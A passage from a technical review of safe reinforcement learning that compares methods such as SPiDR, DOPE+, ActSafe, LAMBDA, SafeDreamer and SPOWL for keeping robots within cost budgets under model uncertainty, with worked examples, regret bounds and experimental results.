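A penalty can also protect a robot that learns only in simulation. Its designers do not know some of the simulator's parameters, such as the robot's mass or motor strength. The common remedy is domain randomisation, which trains one policy on many copies of the simulator with randomly drawn parameters. The policy must meet the cost budget on average across the copies.

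*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) shows how this can fail. In one version of its example, a rewarding action leads, with probability 0.6 in every simulator but 0.7 in reality, to a state that costs 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, the action's expected cost is 0.6 × 99 = 59.4 in simulation and 0.7 × 99 = 69.3 in reality. If the budget is 59.4, training selects this action and the real system goes over budget. Drawing more simulators would not help, because they all have the same error.

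SPiDR changes only the cost used to train the policy. At each simulated step, it gives the current state and action to n further simulators with different parameters, and each predicts the next state. The variance of these predictions, summed over the dimensions of the state, is the score v(s, a). SPiDR then trains the policy on the cost c + λv with any standard method for constrained reinforcement learning. Eight simulators were enough to stay within budget in the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number, and the extra running time was small.

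The simulation lemma again justifies the penalty, this time with a distance that grows with the gap between predicted states. A large enough λ makes λv an upper bound on the lemma's error term with high probability, provided that reality is close to the average simulator and that the simulated next states always vary by some minimum amount. Without the second assumption, noise-free simulators that shared the same error would make identical predictions, and the penalty would be zero where it was needed.

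SPiDR met its budget on two real robots: a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles (five trials per policy), and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow walking commands without bending its joints too far (ten trials per policy). Domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots. SPiDR lost little reward by being cautious in these trials. It did about as well as domain randomisation on the Go1 and better on the car, where the domain-randomised policy drove so fast that it often overshot the goal.

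As and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies on the race-car task. Widening the range of simulated throttle strengths did not make domain randomisation safe in a simulated test. Training with a smaller budget reduced collisions on the real car, but the car still exceeded the limit, even when the training budget was zero. One reason is that the training algorithm failed to find a policy with zero cost. A smaller budget also applies the same margin everywhere, whereas the penalty λv is largest where the simulators' predictions differ most.

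The weak point is the choice of λ. As and colleagues recommend a first guess that makes λv about as large as the cost. They then test the policy on the real robot, starting with the largest candidate value, and lower λ until the real cost approaches the budget. Testing therefore starts on the cautious side, which CAP's feedback does not ensure. But the first deployment is safe only if the largest candidate is large enough, and choosing it requires judging how good the simulator is.

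Other groups have since tested SPiDR in simulation. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, found it safe on three tasks after tuning the penalty separately for each. They object that its guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the specific policy about to run in a given environment. Their own method tests each new policy before it runs by reweighting data from a policy that is already operating safely. It earned more reward than SPiDR but used up to ten million steps of data from the target environment, while SPiDR used none.

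*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) reports a cost of 11.2 for SPiDR on a navigation task with a limit of 10. Domain randomisation had a cost of 35.9 but earned almost twice the reward. Han and Feng were comparing SPiDR with their own method, so their reward figure for SPiDR may understate what it could earn with careful tuning. SPiDR's small violation of the cost limit shows that its penalty does not guarantee safety in practice.

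### Do penalties restrict too much?

Han and Feng also report that a policy trained with SPiDR may avoid cost by stopping completely. CAP with κ = 10 did much the same on HalfCheetah. The penalty raises the predicted cost of a safe place if the model is uncertain there, so the agent avoids it as it would a dangerous one. When the agent learns from its own experience, this can persist, because the agent collects no data in the places it avoids and the penalty there never falls.

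The Bayesian alternative is to drop the penalty and average over the plausible models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two levers 100 times. Its data cover only the first lever, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent pulls this lever every time and expects a total reward of 50. An agent that maximises its average return over the plausible models, and remembers what happened, tries the unknown lever for a while and then commits to the better one.

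Suppose the trial takes ten pulls and always leads to the right choice. If the unknown lever pays 90% of the time, the agent's expected total is 90 instead of 50. If it pays 10% of the time, the expected total is 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.5 = 46, a loss of only 4.

The paper scaled this up to an algorithm called NEUBAY, which learns from fixed datasets, and tested it on 33 of them. It achieved the best average score so far on seven. On the main set of simulated walking and running tasks, it averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the best penalised method. It did relatively well on low-quality data and on data that covered varied behaviour, but badly on narrow data. On a set of maze tasks, it scored 28.8, against 64.9 for the best penalised model-based method.

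Adding a reward penalty to NEUBAY helped in some cases and hurt in others. On the walking and running tasks, a small penalty made no difference on average, and the largest penalty tested lowered the score from 80.1 to 57.4. On the four maze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. But on two datasets for the hopping robot, a penalty nearly doubled the score. How much a penalty restricts the agent therefore depends on the task as well as the penalty's size.

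All of these results concern reward, and the argument for averaging is much weaker for cost. Suppose three equally plausible models predict costs of 0, 0 and 3 for a plan, and the budget is 1. The average is 1, so the plan passes, but if the third model is right, the real cost is three times the budget. Trying the unknown lever was a good idea because a bad lever only loses the agent a few points. If the lever might break the robot, the agent shouldn't pull it even once, because remembering the result won't undo the damage.

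Domain randomisation is a direct test of averaging cost over models, although its policies had no memory. In experiments by As and colleagues, it exceeded the budget on both robots and in all six simulated tasks, while SPiDR met the budget in all of them. This is strong evidence that cost needs some margin for model error.

The margin can shrink as the agent learns about its environment. Han and Feng's method estimates the properties of a new environment from experience. At first it scores each action by its worst predicted costs, then gradually includes milder outcomes as the estimate improves. On the navigation task, it kept the cost at 8.9, below the limit of 10, and earned slightly more reward than SPiDR. Without the cautious start, the cost exceeded the limit at first and fell only as data came in. Han and Feng tested the method only in simulation, and their safety argument assumes that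 the new environment resembles those in training.

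## Optimism about reward with pessimism about cost

A cautious agent collects no data in the states it avoids, so it can miss policies that are equally safe and earn more reward. A common remedy is to be cautious only about cost, evaluating a policy's cost under the worst plausible model and its reward under the best.

### How the rule works

Suppose a car can pass some obstacles by three routes, with a cost budget of 1. Its data so far leave these ranges open:

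| Route | Plausible reward | Plausible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 5 to 6 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Middle | 4 to 9 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Close | 8 to 12 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

The rule excludes the close route because its cost could be 1.6. The car then tries the middle route, which has a higher possible reward than the wide one. If the car also used pessimistic estimates of reward, it would compare the lowest possible rewards, 4 for the middle route and 5 for the wide one. It would therefore take the wide route every time and learn little about the others.

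If the middle route turns out to earn only 4, the car loses a point or two, and the new data lower the upper reward estimate that led it to choose that route. The car would also correct optimism about cost, but only by having collisions. The drive may also show that the tyres grip well. The upper cost estimate for the close route could then fall below 1, and the car could start using that route.

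### When only rewards and costs are unknown

*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) applies the rule to problems with finitely many states and actions. The algorithm, C-UCRL, is given the transition probabilities but has to learn the rewards and costs, which lie between 0 and 1. The paper's example is a Mars rover whose dynamics are known but which has to learn which places are hazardous. The limit d here applies to the average cost per step.

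Write S and A for the numbers of states and actions, and m for the number of constraints. If the agent has tried an action n times in some state by step t, C-UCRL allows for an error of

ε = √( ln(3.3 · S · A · (m + 1) · t³/δ) / (2n) )

in that action's average observed reward and cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, this covers every state, action and episode at once. The algorithm adds ε to both averages, capping them at 1, and finds the policy with the highest inflated reward whose inflated cost is within d. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Its unknowns are the fractions of time the agent spends on each action in each state.

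Suppose a problem has one state, a rewarding action that costs 0.6, a dull action that costs 0.2, and a limit of d = 0.5 on average cost. An agent that knew these costs would choose the rewarding action 75% of the time, since 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the agent must instead estimate the costs, it adds a margin ε to each estimate. With δ = 0.05, ε is 0.16 after 500 tries of each action, so even if its estimates are exact, the agent may choose the rewarding action only 34% of the time. After 50,000 tries of each, ε is 0.02 and the share rises to 70%. Zheng and Ratliff simulated a two-action problem with the same optimum, and the rewarding action's share never exceeded 75%.

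With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy C-UCRL runs is provably within the cost limit. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy within the limit, provably grows at most roughly as t^{3/4} over t steps, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

C-UCRL begins every episode with a safe baseline policy, and the regret proof requires this baseline to keep trying every action in every state. This is a strong requirement, because the baseline must stay within the limit while sometimes taking the most dangerous actions available. It can do so when the limit is on average cost, but not when certain states must never be entered.

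### When the transitions are unknown too

Upper estimates of cost are not enough if the agent also has to learn where its actions lead, because a planner that picks the most favourable plausible transitions could make costly states look unreachable.

*DOPE* (2021) therefore inflates the costs further to cover errors in the transitions, for the same reason as the penalties derived from the simulation lemma. With T steps per episode and a cost of at most 1 per step, a transition error can change future cost by at most T times its size. The possible error doubles because the planner's model and the real one can lie on opposite sides of the estimate. Each episode then runs as follows.

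1. Use visit counts to compute confidence intervals for the transition probabilities, rewards and costs.
2. Raise each cost to the top of its interval and add the transition penalty. Raise the rewards as well.
3. Choose a policy and a plausible transition model together, to maximise inflated reward while keeping inflated cost within d.
4. Run the policy and update the counts.

The agent picks a favourable model in the third step, but a policy's inflated cost under any plausible model is at least its cost under the true model. A policy that passes the check is therefore within budget with high probability.

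In early episodes, the inflated costs can be so high that no policy meets the budget, so *DOPE* runs a known safe baseline until it has enough data. After that, the agent can try untested actions if it takes them rarely. If an untested action could add 20 to the episode's cost and the agent is 1 under budget, it may take that action in 5% of episodes. This keeps the average cost within budget, though single episodes may exceed it.

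### Why a baseline close to the budget slows learning

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, refine this method into DOPE+. Let K be the number of episodes and Δ = d − J_c(π_b, f*) the slack that the baseline policy π_b leaves in the budget. The agent must know the baseline's expected cost in advance. With high probability, no episode's policy exceeds the budget, and total regret is at most of the order of

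T^{2.5} · S · √(A·K) / Δ,

apart from logarithms and a term that does not grow with K.

- **√K** means that the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.
- **S√A** reflects the number of transition probabilities that the agent has to estimate.
- **T^{2.5}** arises because longer episodes put more reward at stake and give errors more steps in which to matter. If Δ grows in proportion to T, the combined factor is T^{1.5}, which no algorithm can improve on.
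- **1/Δ** is the price of a baseline that already uses most of the budget.

A mixture of policies, which Yu and colleagues also use in their proof, explains the last factor. Suppose the best policy costs exactly d, the baseline costs d − Δ, and model error adds a margin u to both estimates. If the agent follows the best policy with probability α and the baseline otherwise, the check requires

αd + (1 − α)(d − Δ) + u ≤ d, or α ≤ 1 − u/Δ.

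The same model uncertainty reduces reward more when the slack Δ is small. With u = 0.1, the agent can follow the best policy 80% of the time if Δ = 0.5, half the time if Δ = 0.2, and never if Δ = 0.1.

The slack Δ also determines how long the baseline has to run at the start, because the margin u must first fall below Δ. The margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes. Yu and colleagues find that about T³S²A/Δ² episodes are enough, again ignoring constants and logarithms, so halving the slack quadruples the number of baseline episodes.

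DOPE+ has been compared with five earlier algorithms, three of which appear in the table below. OptCMDP uses optimistic estimates of cost. OptPess-LP was the first to combine zero violations with a regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K. Violation here means the total amount by which the policies' expected costs exceed the budget across all episodes, where episodes under budget do not offset those over it.

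| Algorithm | Regret bound | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | T² S √(AK) | up to T² S √(AK) |
| OptPess-LP | T³ S^{1.5} √(AK) / Δ | 0 |
| DOPE | T³ S √(AK) / Δ | 0 |
| DOPE+ | T^{2.5} S √(AK) / Δ | 0 |

DOPE+ gains a factor of √T over DOPE by using a smaller transition penalty. DOPE sets its penalty to cover the largest possible change in future cost at every step. Yu and colleagues show that future cost cannot vary that much at every step of the same episode, so a smaller total penalty is enough.

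In a test with three states, 30 steps per episode and 200,000 episodes, neither DOPE nor DOPE+ exceeded the budget, and DOPE+ had lower regret. But the experiment is very unlikely to have used the theorem's penalty. For a problem of this size, one term of that penalty still exceeds 100,000 per step after 200,000 visits, while the highest real cost per step is 1, so no policy could stay within the budget once the penalty was added to its estimated cost. The result is therefore evidence for a scaled-down penalty, which the proof does not cover.

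### Turning the choice of model into an action

Visit counts don't help when states are continuous, because the same state almost never recurs. A car, for example, almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed. A Gaussian process can still provide a set of plausible models, but searching that set for the best or worst one is generally intractable.

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, turn this search into an ordinary control problem. Their algorithm, H-UCRL, writes each plausible model as

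f(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η(s, a),

where every component of η lies between −1 and 1. The planner treats η as an additional action. In the model, it controls both the throttle and η, and on the real car it applies only the throttle. Curi and colleagues call this hallucinated control, because the agent plans as if it could choose how the model's errors turn out. Any standard planner can do this, at the price of one extra input per state dimension.

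Suppose a car brakes from 3 m/s, with time steps of 0.05 seconds. The model predicts a speed of 2.775 m/s after one step, with σ = 0.03 m/s and β = 2.5, so βσ = 0.075 m/s. The last column gives the stopping distance if η stays constant until the car stops.

| η | Speed after one step | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.70 m/s | 6 m/s² | 0.75 m |
| 0 | 2.775 m/s | 4.5 m/s² | 1.0 m |
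| +1 | 2.85 m/s | 3 m/s² | 1.5 m |

If the barrier is 1.2 m away, the mean model predicts that the car will stop in time. A planner that chooses η to maximise cost picks +1 and predicts a collision. One that chooses η to maximise reward picks −1, which lets it plan to brake later and arrive earlier. Using a separate η for each makes the planner optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. H-UCRL uses only the optimistic η because its problem has no cost constraint.

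The method needs reliable uncertainty estimates only for single steps, which are easier to obtain than for whole trajectories. But η can introduce the most extreme error separately in each state, and these errors compound, so the regret bound contains the factor β^T. With β = 6.5, this factor is about 130 million for a ten-step episode. The bound therefore shows that learning eventually succeeds but gives little indication of how soon.

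In experiments with neural network ensembles, optimism helped most when trying new actions brought an immediate penalty. Curi and colleagues compared methods for swinging a simulated pendulum upright, with a reward only near the top and a penalty for using the motor. Every method succeeded without the penalty, but only H-UCRL succeeded at the highest penalty, where a method that averaged over the plausible models left the pendulum hanging. On two robot-arm tasks with smoother rewards, optimism made no difference.

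### An adversary, and violations bounded only in sum

Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add an adversary that disturbs the system, for example by changing the surface on which a car brakes. Their algorithm, RH-UCRL, has no cost constraint. It chooses the agent's policy with an optimistic η and the adversary's with a pessimistic one, and after training it returns the agent's policy with the best pessimistic performance. During training, the agent experiences the adversary's disturbances on the real system. In a simulated pole-balancing task, RH-UCRL was the only method tested whose policy withstood a worst-case adversary.

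Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, added one in April 2026. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, subtracts λ · max(0, J_c − d) from the reward, so the penalty applies only to cost above the budget. They prove that both regret and the summed violation,

Σ_k max(0, J_c(π_k, f*) − d),

grow more slowly than the number of episodes K, with J_c here including the adversary's disturbances. The average violation therefore shrinks to zero, but individual policies may exceed the budget during training. If the sum grew as 10√K, for example, the average violation would be 1 after 100 episodes and 0.1 after 10,000, while the total rose from 100 to 1,000. Ganguly and colleagues leave zero violation to future work.

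The algorithm allows violations because it departs from the rule of being optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It chooses the agent's policy using optimistic estimates of both the reward and the constraint, and uses pessimistic estimates only for the adversary's policy.

A larger penalty λ gives a better guarantee on violations but a worse one on reward. The theorem sets λ = K^κ, with κ between 0 and ½. Ignoring factors for model complexity, the regret bound then grows as K^{½+κ}, while the proof of the violation bound contains a term that grows as K^{1−κ}. At κ = ¼, the regret bound and this term both grow as K^{¾}.

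In simulated cart-pole and pendulum tasks, RHC-UCRL kept its cost within the limit, and RH-UCRL did not. The comparison is weak evidence because RH-UCRL had no information about the limit. The experiments also used neural networks and hand-picked values of λ (30 and 50).

### ActSafe: exploring to enlarge the safe set

Optimism about reward can still leave an agent stuck. In the example with three routes, suppose the middle route could earn at most 5.5. The car would then stay on the wide route, which could earn 6, and never gather the data that might show the close route to be safe. SafeOpt avoids this by also testing unrewarding settings at the edge of its safe set. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) extends that idea to policies for systems with learned dynamics.

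ActSafe keeps a set of policies that it considers safe, starting from an initial set S_0 that the designer supplies. After episode n, it computes a pessimistic cost for each policy in the set,

P_n(π) = the highest J_c(π, f) over all plausible models f.

A new policy π joins the set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d, where D bounds the difference between their real costs. Learning then has two stages.

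1. **Expansion.** For n* episodes, ActSafe ignores the task's reward. It runs the safe policy expected to pass through the states and actions where the model is least certain, which means the highest sum of ‖σ(s_t, a_t)‖ along the trajectory. It judges this sum optimistically, by the plausible model that makes it largest. The new data reduce the uncertainty, the pessimistic costs fall, and more policies join the set.
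2. **Exploitation.** ActSafe then maximises the task's reward within the enlarged set.

The theory behind ActSafe assumes that the reward and cost functions are known, the dynamics and cost are Lipschitz continuous, the noise is Gaussian, and, for the Gaussian process, the designer knows a bound B on the norm of f*. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs satisfies J_c(π_n, f*) ≤ d. This guarantees safety during training, rather than bounding the sum of violations.

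The theorem also promises near-optimal reward after enough exploration. Let h be the number of times the safe set has to expand and ε the acceptable loss of reward. The expansion stage is long enough once

n* / (γ β⁴) ≥ (h + 1) · T⁶ · M / ε²,

where γ is the information gain, β is the number of standard deviations, and M collects constants such as the noise level and the number of state dimensions. For T = 100, the factor T⁶ is a trillion, so this shows that exploration ends but gives no usable estimate of when. The promise also covers only policies that ActSafe can reach from S_0 through a chain of safe ones.

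Those steps can be tiny. If two policies' actions differ by x at every time step and the cost per time step is at most 1, D is roughly T² · L_f · x/σ_w, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. With T = 100, L_f = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, a difference of 0.001 gives D = 100, the maximum cost of an episode. To keep D below 0.5, the actions must differ by less than 0.000005.

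The implementation drops D and accepts any policy whose cost is within budget under every plausible model. This is still safe if the true dynamics are among the plausible models. But while the model is poor, this check can reject even the policies in S_0, which the original set always retains.

### ActSafe in practice

As and colleagues tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart-pole. The pendulum had to stay below an angular speed of 6, and the cart-pole's cost rose when the cart moved more than 0.5 from the centre. After ten episodes of exploration, a planner used the learned model to swing the pole upright. ActSafe incurred no cost during learning in either task, while a version that used only the mean model and OPAX, an exploration method that ignores constraints, both did. Because of this caution, ActSafe reached a lower final reward than the other two.

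Even in these tests, As and colleagues took the highest cost among a number of random simulated trajectories rather than computing the worst plausible model. Each trajectory drew a new model error at every step, so the errors partly cancelled, as in the earlier example of a constant sideways drift. The clean record on two small systems is encouraging but does not confirm the guarantee.

The version for camera images is further from the theory. It replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of latent world models, and the worst-case search with a penalised cost, c + λ‖σ‖. As and colleagues compute σ from the ensemble's disagreement and tune λ by hand. Nothing ensures that the true dynamics lie within the range this penalty covers. A randomly initialised network also gives no useful information about safety, so the agent first collects 200,000 steps of data with no safety requirement. These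 steps are only 4% of the training data, but they make up 200 full episodes in which the agent may crash.

After this warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than three other methods on three Safety Gym navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per episode. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns from images. In versions of the tasks that gave reward only near the goal, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued reward from the start, and exceeded the budget only once.

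Caution can speed up exploration. On a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, a million steps of exploration were enough for ActSafe, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, OPAX spent time in unsafe regions that were irrelevant to the task, whereas the safety constraint kept ActSafe in a smaller area.

Some of ActSafe's safety came from its optimiser, a log-barrier method in which the penalty rises steeply as the predicted cost approaches the budget. When As and colleagues replaced it with an augmented Lagrangian, which raises the penalty in response to violations, the agent failed to stay within the budget throughout learning, even with the same warm-up.

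They also replaced the warm-up with 300,000 steps in a simulator, then changed the robot's motor or the floor's damping. Without both the uncertainty penalty and the log barrier, the agent did not always stay within budget after the change. The penalty made the transfer safer but sometimes reduced the reward. This setup avoids unsafe data collection on the real robot, but its safety depends on how closely the simulator matches reality and whether λ is large enough to cover the difference.

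## Constrained planning in neural and latent world models

The image version of ActSafe belongs to a group of methods that learn the environment's dynamics, rewards and costs from data. The earliest of these methods gave neural networks measured positions and speeds as input. Later ones often use camera images, so the model must also learn to recognise hazards in them. The methods differ mainly in how they account for errors in the learned model, and some do not account for them at all.

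### Scoring a plan by its worst prediction

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* introduced an early version of constrained planning with neural world models for Safety Gym, where a simulated robot must reach a goal without entering marked hazards or touching vases. The method trains an ensemble of four or five networks and plans at every time step.

1. Draw 500 sequences of eight actions from a Gaussian distribution.
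2. Simulate each sequence separately in every network.
3. Average the predicted rewards over the networks, but take the highest predicted cost at each step.
4. Discard the sequences that violate the constraint on this estimate, and keep the 12 with the highest reward. If none are left, keep the 12 with the lowest cost.
5. Fit a new Gaussian to these sequences and repeat, up to eight times. Then apply the first action of the best sequence.

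Write ĉ for the learned cost, which is 0 or 1, and s^b for the states that network b predicts. The cost of a sequence is then

Σ_t 0.4^t · max_b ĉ(s^b_{t+1}).

If one network predicts a collision only at the third step and another only at the fifth, the sum counts two collisions, although each network predicts only one. The method also applies a sequence it has checked, whereas CAP applies an unchecked average.

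The comparison method used the same networks but reduced the reward by a penalty for each predicted violation. The table shows how many of the first 10,000 training steps had a violation (a hazard entered or a vase touched), averaged over three runs.

| Task | Robust method | Penalty on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 |
| Car robot, level 1 | 7 | 104 |
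| Car robot, level 2 | 96 | 578 |

The robust method earned slightly less reward. It also had an easier problem than a robot with a camera, because it received the relative coordinates of nearby objects.

### LAMBDA: sampling whole world models

As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, moved to images of 64 by 64 pixels from the robot's viewpoint. Their algorithm, LAMBDA, uses a latent world model called a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). After every episode, LAMBDA repeats these steps 100 times:

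1. Train the world model on recorded sequences, including a classifier that predicts cost.
2. Draw five sets of network weights from an approximate posterior, a distribution over the weights that the data make plausible. Each set is a complete world model.
3. Run the current policy for 15 steps in each model, starting from recorded states. Networks called critics estimate the reward and cost that would follow.
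4. Take the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates, which may come from different models.
5. Change the policy to increase the upper reward estimate, less a penalty based on the upper cost estimate.

The penalty's weight λ changes with every update:

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(Ĵ_c − d)),

where Ĵ_c is the upper cost estimate and ρ is a step size that grows slowly. Suppose the five models predict costs of 18, 20, 22, 24 and 31, and the budget is 25. The average is 23, so a rule based on the average would lower λ. LAMBDA uses 31 and raises it. CAP's update has the same form but uses the real cost of the last episode. LAMBDA can react before the agent does any harm, but if all five models underestimate the cost, λ falls when it should rise.

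LAMBDA is Bayesian in that it aims to stay within budget under every model that the data leave plausible. Doing this exactly is infeasible, so the algorithm makes two approximations. First, it approximates the posterior using SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a single network passes through during training. SWAG needs less computation and memory than an ensemble, but the Gaussian describes only the region of weight space that one training run visited.

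The second approximation replaces the worst plausible model with the worst of five. Even if the posterior were exact, so that the true dynamics were a sixth draw from it, a given policy's true cost would exceed all five estimates with probability 1/6. Reducing that to 5% would take 19 models. Each model also simulates only one random trajectory from each starting state, so the highest estimate partly reflects noise.

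As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. After one or two million steps, its average cost was between 9.1 and 23.1. None of the three model-free methods they compared it with met the budget on all six tasks. LAMBDA failed to learn one task, pushing a box to a goal, because the box hid the goal from the camera. It succeeded when As and colleagues made the box partly transparent.

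LAMBDA's world model was also tested with a cross-entropy planner that rejects unsafe action sequences, as the robust method does. The planner did much worse than LAMBDA's policy. It had no critics to estimate what happens beyond the planned steps, and it probably failed to find goals that were out of view. LAMBDA's policy typically turned the robot until the goal came into view.

### A barrier in place of a multiplier

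The multiplier λ rises only once the estimated cost is over budget. As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, replaced it with a penalty that acts earlier. Their algorithm, CERL, maximises

J_r(π) + η log(d − Ĵ_c(π)),

where η is a small constant and Ĵ_c is again the highest cost estimate among several models. The weight on reducing cost is η/(d − Ĵ_c). With a budget of 25, this is η/10 at an estimated cost of 15, η at 24 and 10η at 24.9. The optimiser also shortens its steps near the limit so that no update crosses it.

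The logarithm is undefined once the estimated cost reaches the budget, so the first policy must already be safe. The barrier also relies on an accurate cost estimate. If the real cost is 5 higher than estimated, a policy with an estimated cost of 22 is over budget.

CERL also drops LAMBDA's optimism about reward from its objective and estimates uncertainty with an ensemble instead of SWAG. Ensembles have worked well in models of measured positions and speeds, but *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) identifies limitations of such uncertainty estimates in latent models like the RSSM.

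As and colleagues compared the two algorithms on three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, over five million steps. CERL stayed within the budget of 25 throughout training, while LAMBDA took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to meet it. CERL's final reward was slightly lower than LAMBDA's on one task. The training curves show the median of five runs, so an individual run may still have exceeded the budget. As and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind the optimiser's guarantee are practically impossible to verify.

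### SafeDreamer: low cost without an uncertainty estimate

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) builds on DreamerV3, a later and more stable latent world model than the one LAMBDA uses. SafeDreamer has three variants.

- **Planning only (OSRP)** searches for a safe, rewarding action sequence at every time step with constrained cross-entropy planning. It adds up the predicted cost of a short plan and scales the total to a full episode. With a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps, a 15-step plan passes if its predicted total is below 25 × 15/1,000 = 0.375, so a single near-certain collision rules it out.
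- **Planning with a multiplier (OSRP-Lag)** ranks the plans that pass this check by reward minus λ times their long-run cost, which a critic estimates. The real cost of each episode determines λ.
- **Policy learning only (BSRP-Lag)** trains a policy on 15-step rollouts in the model, with the same kind of penalty as LAMBDA. It does not plan when it acts, which makes it faster.

Planning earned more reward where obstacles moved, while the learned policy was better at pushing a box, which took a precise manoeuvre that the planner struggled to find.

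None of the SafeDreamer variants estimates epistemic uncertainty. SafeDreamer trains a single world model, whose random internal states represent noise rather than uncertainty about the model. It combines a planner, a cost model and a critic to balance their errors, but all three depend on the same learned states. If the model has not learned that a region is dangerous, nothing in SafeDreamer makes the agent avoid it.

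After two million steps on five image-based tasks, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag variant nevertheless earned similar reward to LAMBDA at 94.3% lower cost. Huang and colleagues describe its final performance as nearly zero-cost. They found that the size of the internal state and the training signal for reconstructing images greatly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce cost, which suggests that its safety comes from an accurate model.

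### SPOWL and MUARL: deciding when to trust a plan

Reconstructing images uses model capacity on details that a planner may not need. *TD-MPC2* (2023) trains its latent model to predict rewards and future returns without reconstructing observations. This could be a problem for safety because, as *Towards Safe World Models* points out, two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something that determines which action is safe.

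Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, therefore train a TD-MPC2 model to predict cost as well. Adding a decoder that reconstructs the observations reduced reward without improving safety. This differs from SafeDreamer's result, perhaps because the robots in the 2025 study received sensor readings, which contain much less irrelevant detail than images.

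Their algorithm, SPOWL, also addresses the choice of cost threshold for planning. In their tests, a low fixed threshold stopped the agent from exploring, and a high one caused many more violations. SPOWL instead compares plans with a policy that it trains under a cost constraint:

1. Simulate the policy for three steps several times, and average its predicted reward and cost. Both averages include estimates of what follows.
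2. Keep a candidate plan only if it has at least that much reward and at most that much cost.
3. Compare the first action of the resulting plan with the policy's own action. Apply the planned action only if its estimated long-run reward is at least as high and its long-run cost at least as low. Otherwise, use the policy's action.

Planning supplied over 60% of the actions, and switching between planning and the policy generally did better than using either alone. But the threshold is relative to the policy's predicted cost, so if an untrained policy has a predicted cost of 40, a plan with a cost of 39 passes. The policy is a useful fallback only after it has become safe.

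MUARL, a 2026 method from *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, also starts from TD-MPC2 but constrains uncertainty directly. A single network gives evidential estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The planner penalises action sequences for excess predicted cost and for model uncertainty, with a separate adaptive multiplier for each. CAP adds the two, so a low predicted cost can offset high uncertainty. MUARL's separate constraint penalises plans that pass through states where the model is uncertain, even if the predicted cost there is zero.

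In a navigation task with a simulated car, MUARL's uncertainty estimates detected unfamiliar inputs markedly better than a stochastic ensemble did. In Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, MUARL accumulated less cost than model-free and other model-based methods. The better detection does not show that the uncertainty constraint caused the lower cost.

### Low final cost, high training cost

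Most of these results describe the policy at the end of training. Latyshev and colleagues also report the average cost during training for SPOWL and for SafeDreamer, which they reran on sensor readings. The table gives the final cost per episode and the average cost per 1,000 steps (the usual episode length) over five million training steps.

| Task | SPOWL, final | SPOWL, training | SafeDreamer, final | SafeDreamer, training |
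|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal 1 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| Point, goal 2 | 4.8 | 28.0 | 0 | 22.1 |
| Point, push 1 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Point, button 1 | 5.4 | 26.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 |
| Car, goal 1 | 1.0 | 11.3 | 0 | 12.7 |
| Doggo, goal 1 | 0.3 | 28.6 | 0 | 26.0 |
| Ant, goal 1 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0 | 21.8 |

A final cost near zero is therefore poor evidence that the agent was safe during training. If SPOWL's cost on the first task was 1.5 throughout the second half of training, it must have averaged about 25 in the first half. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur early in training.

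A final cost of zero can also mean the agent has learned very little. SafeDreamer's rewards on the last two tasks were 1.1 and 0.2, while SPOWL's were 19.0 and 38.9. The comparison may be unfair to SafeDreamer, because its competitors ran it on inputs other than the images used in its main tests.

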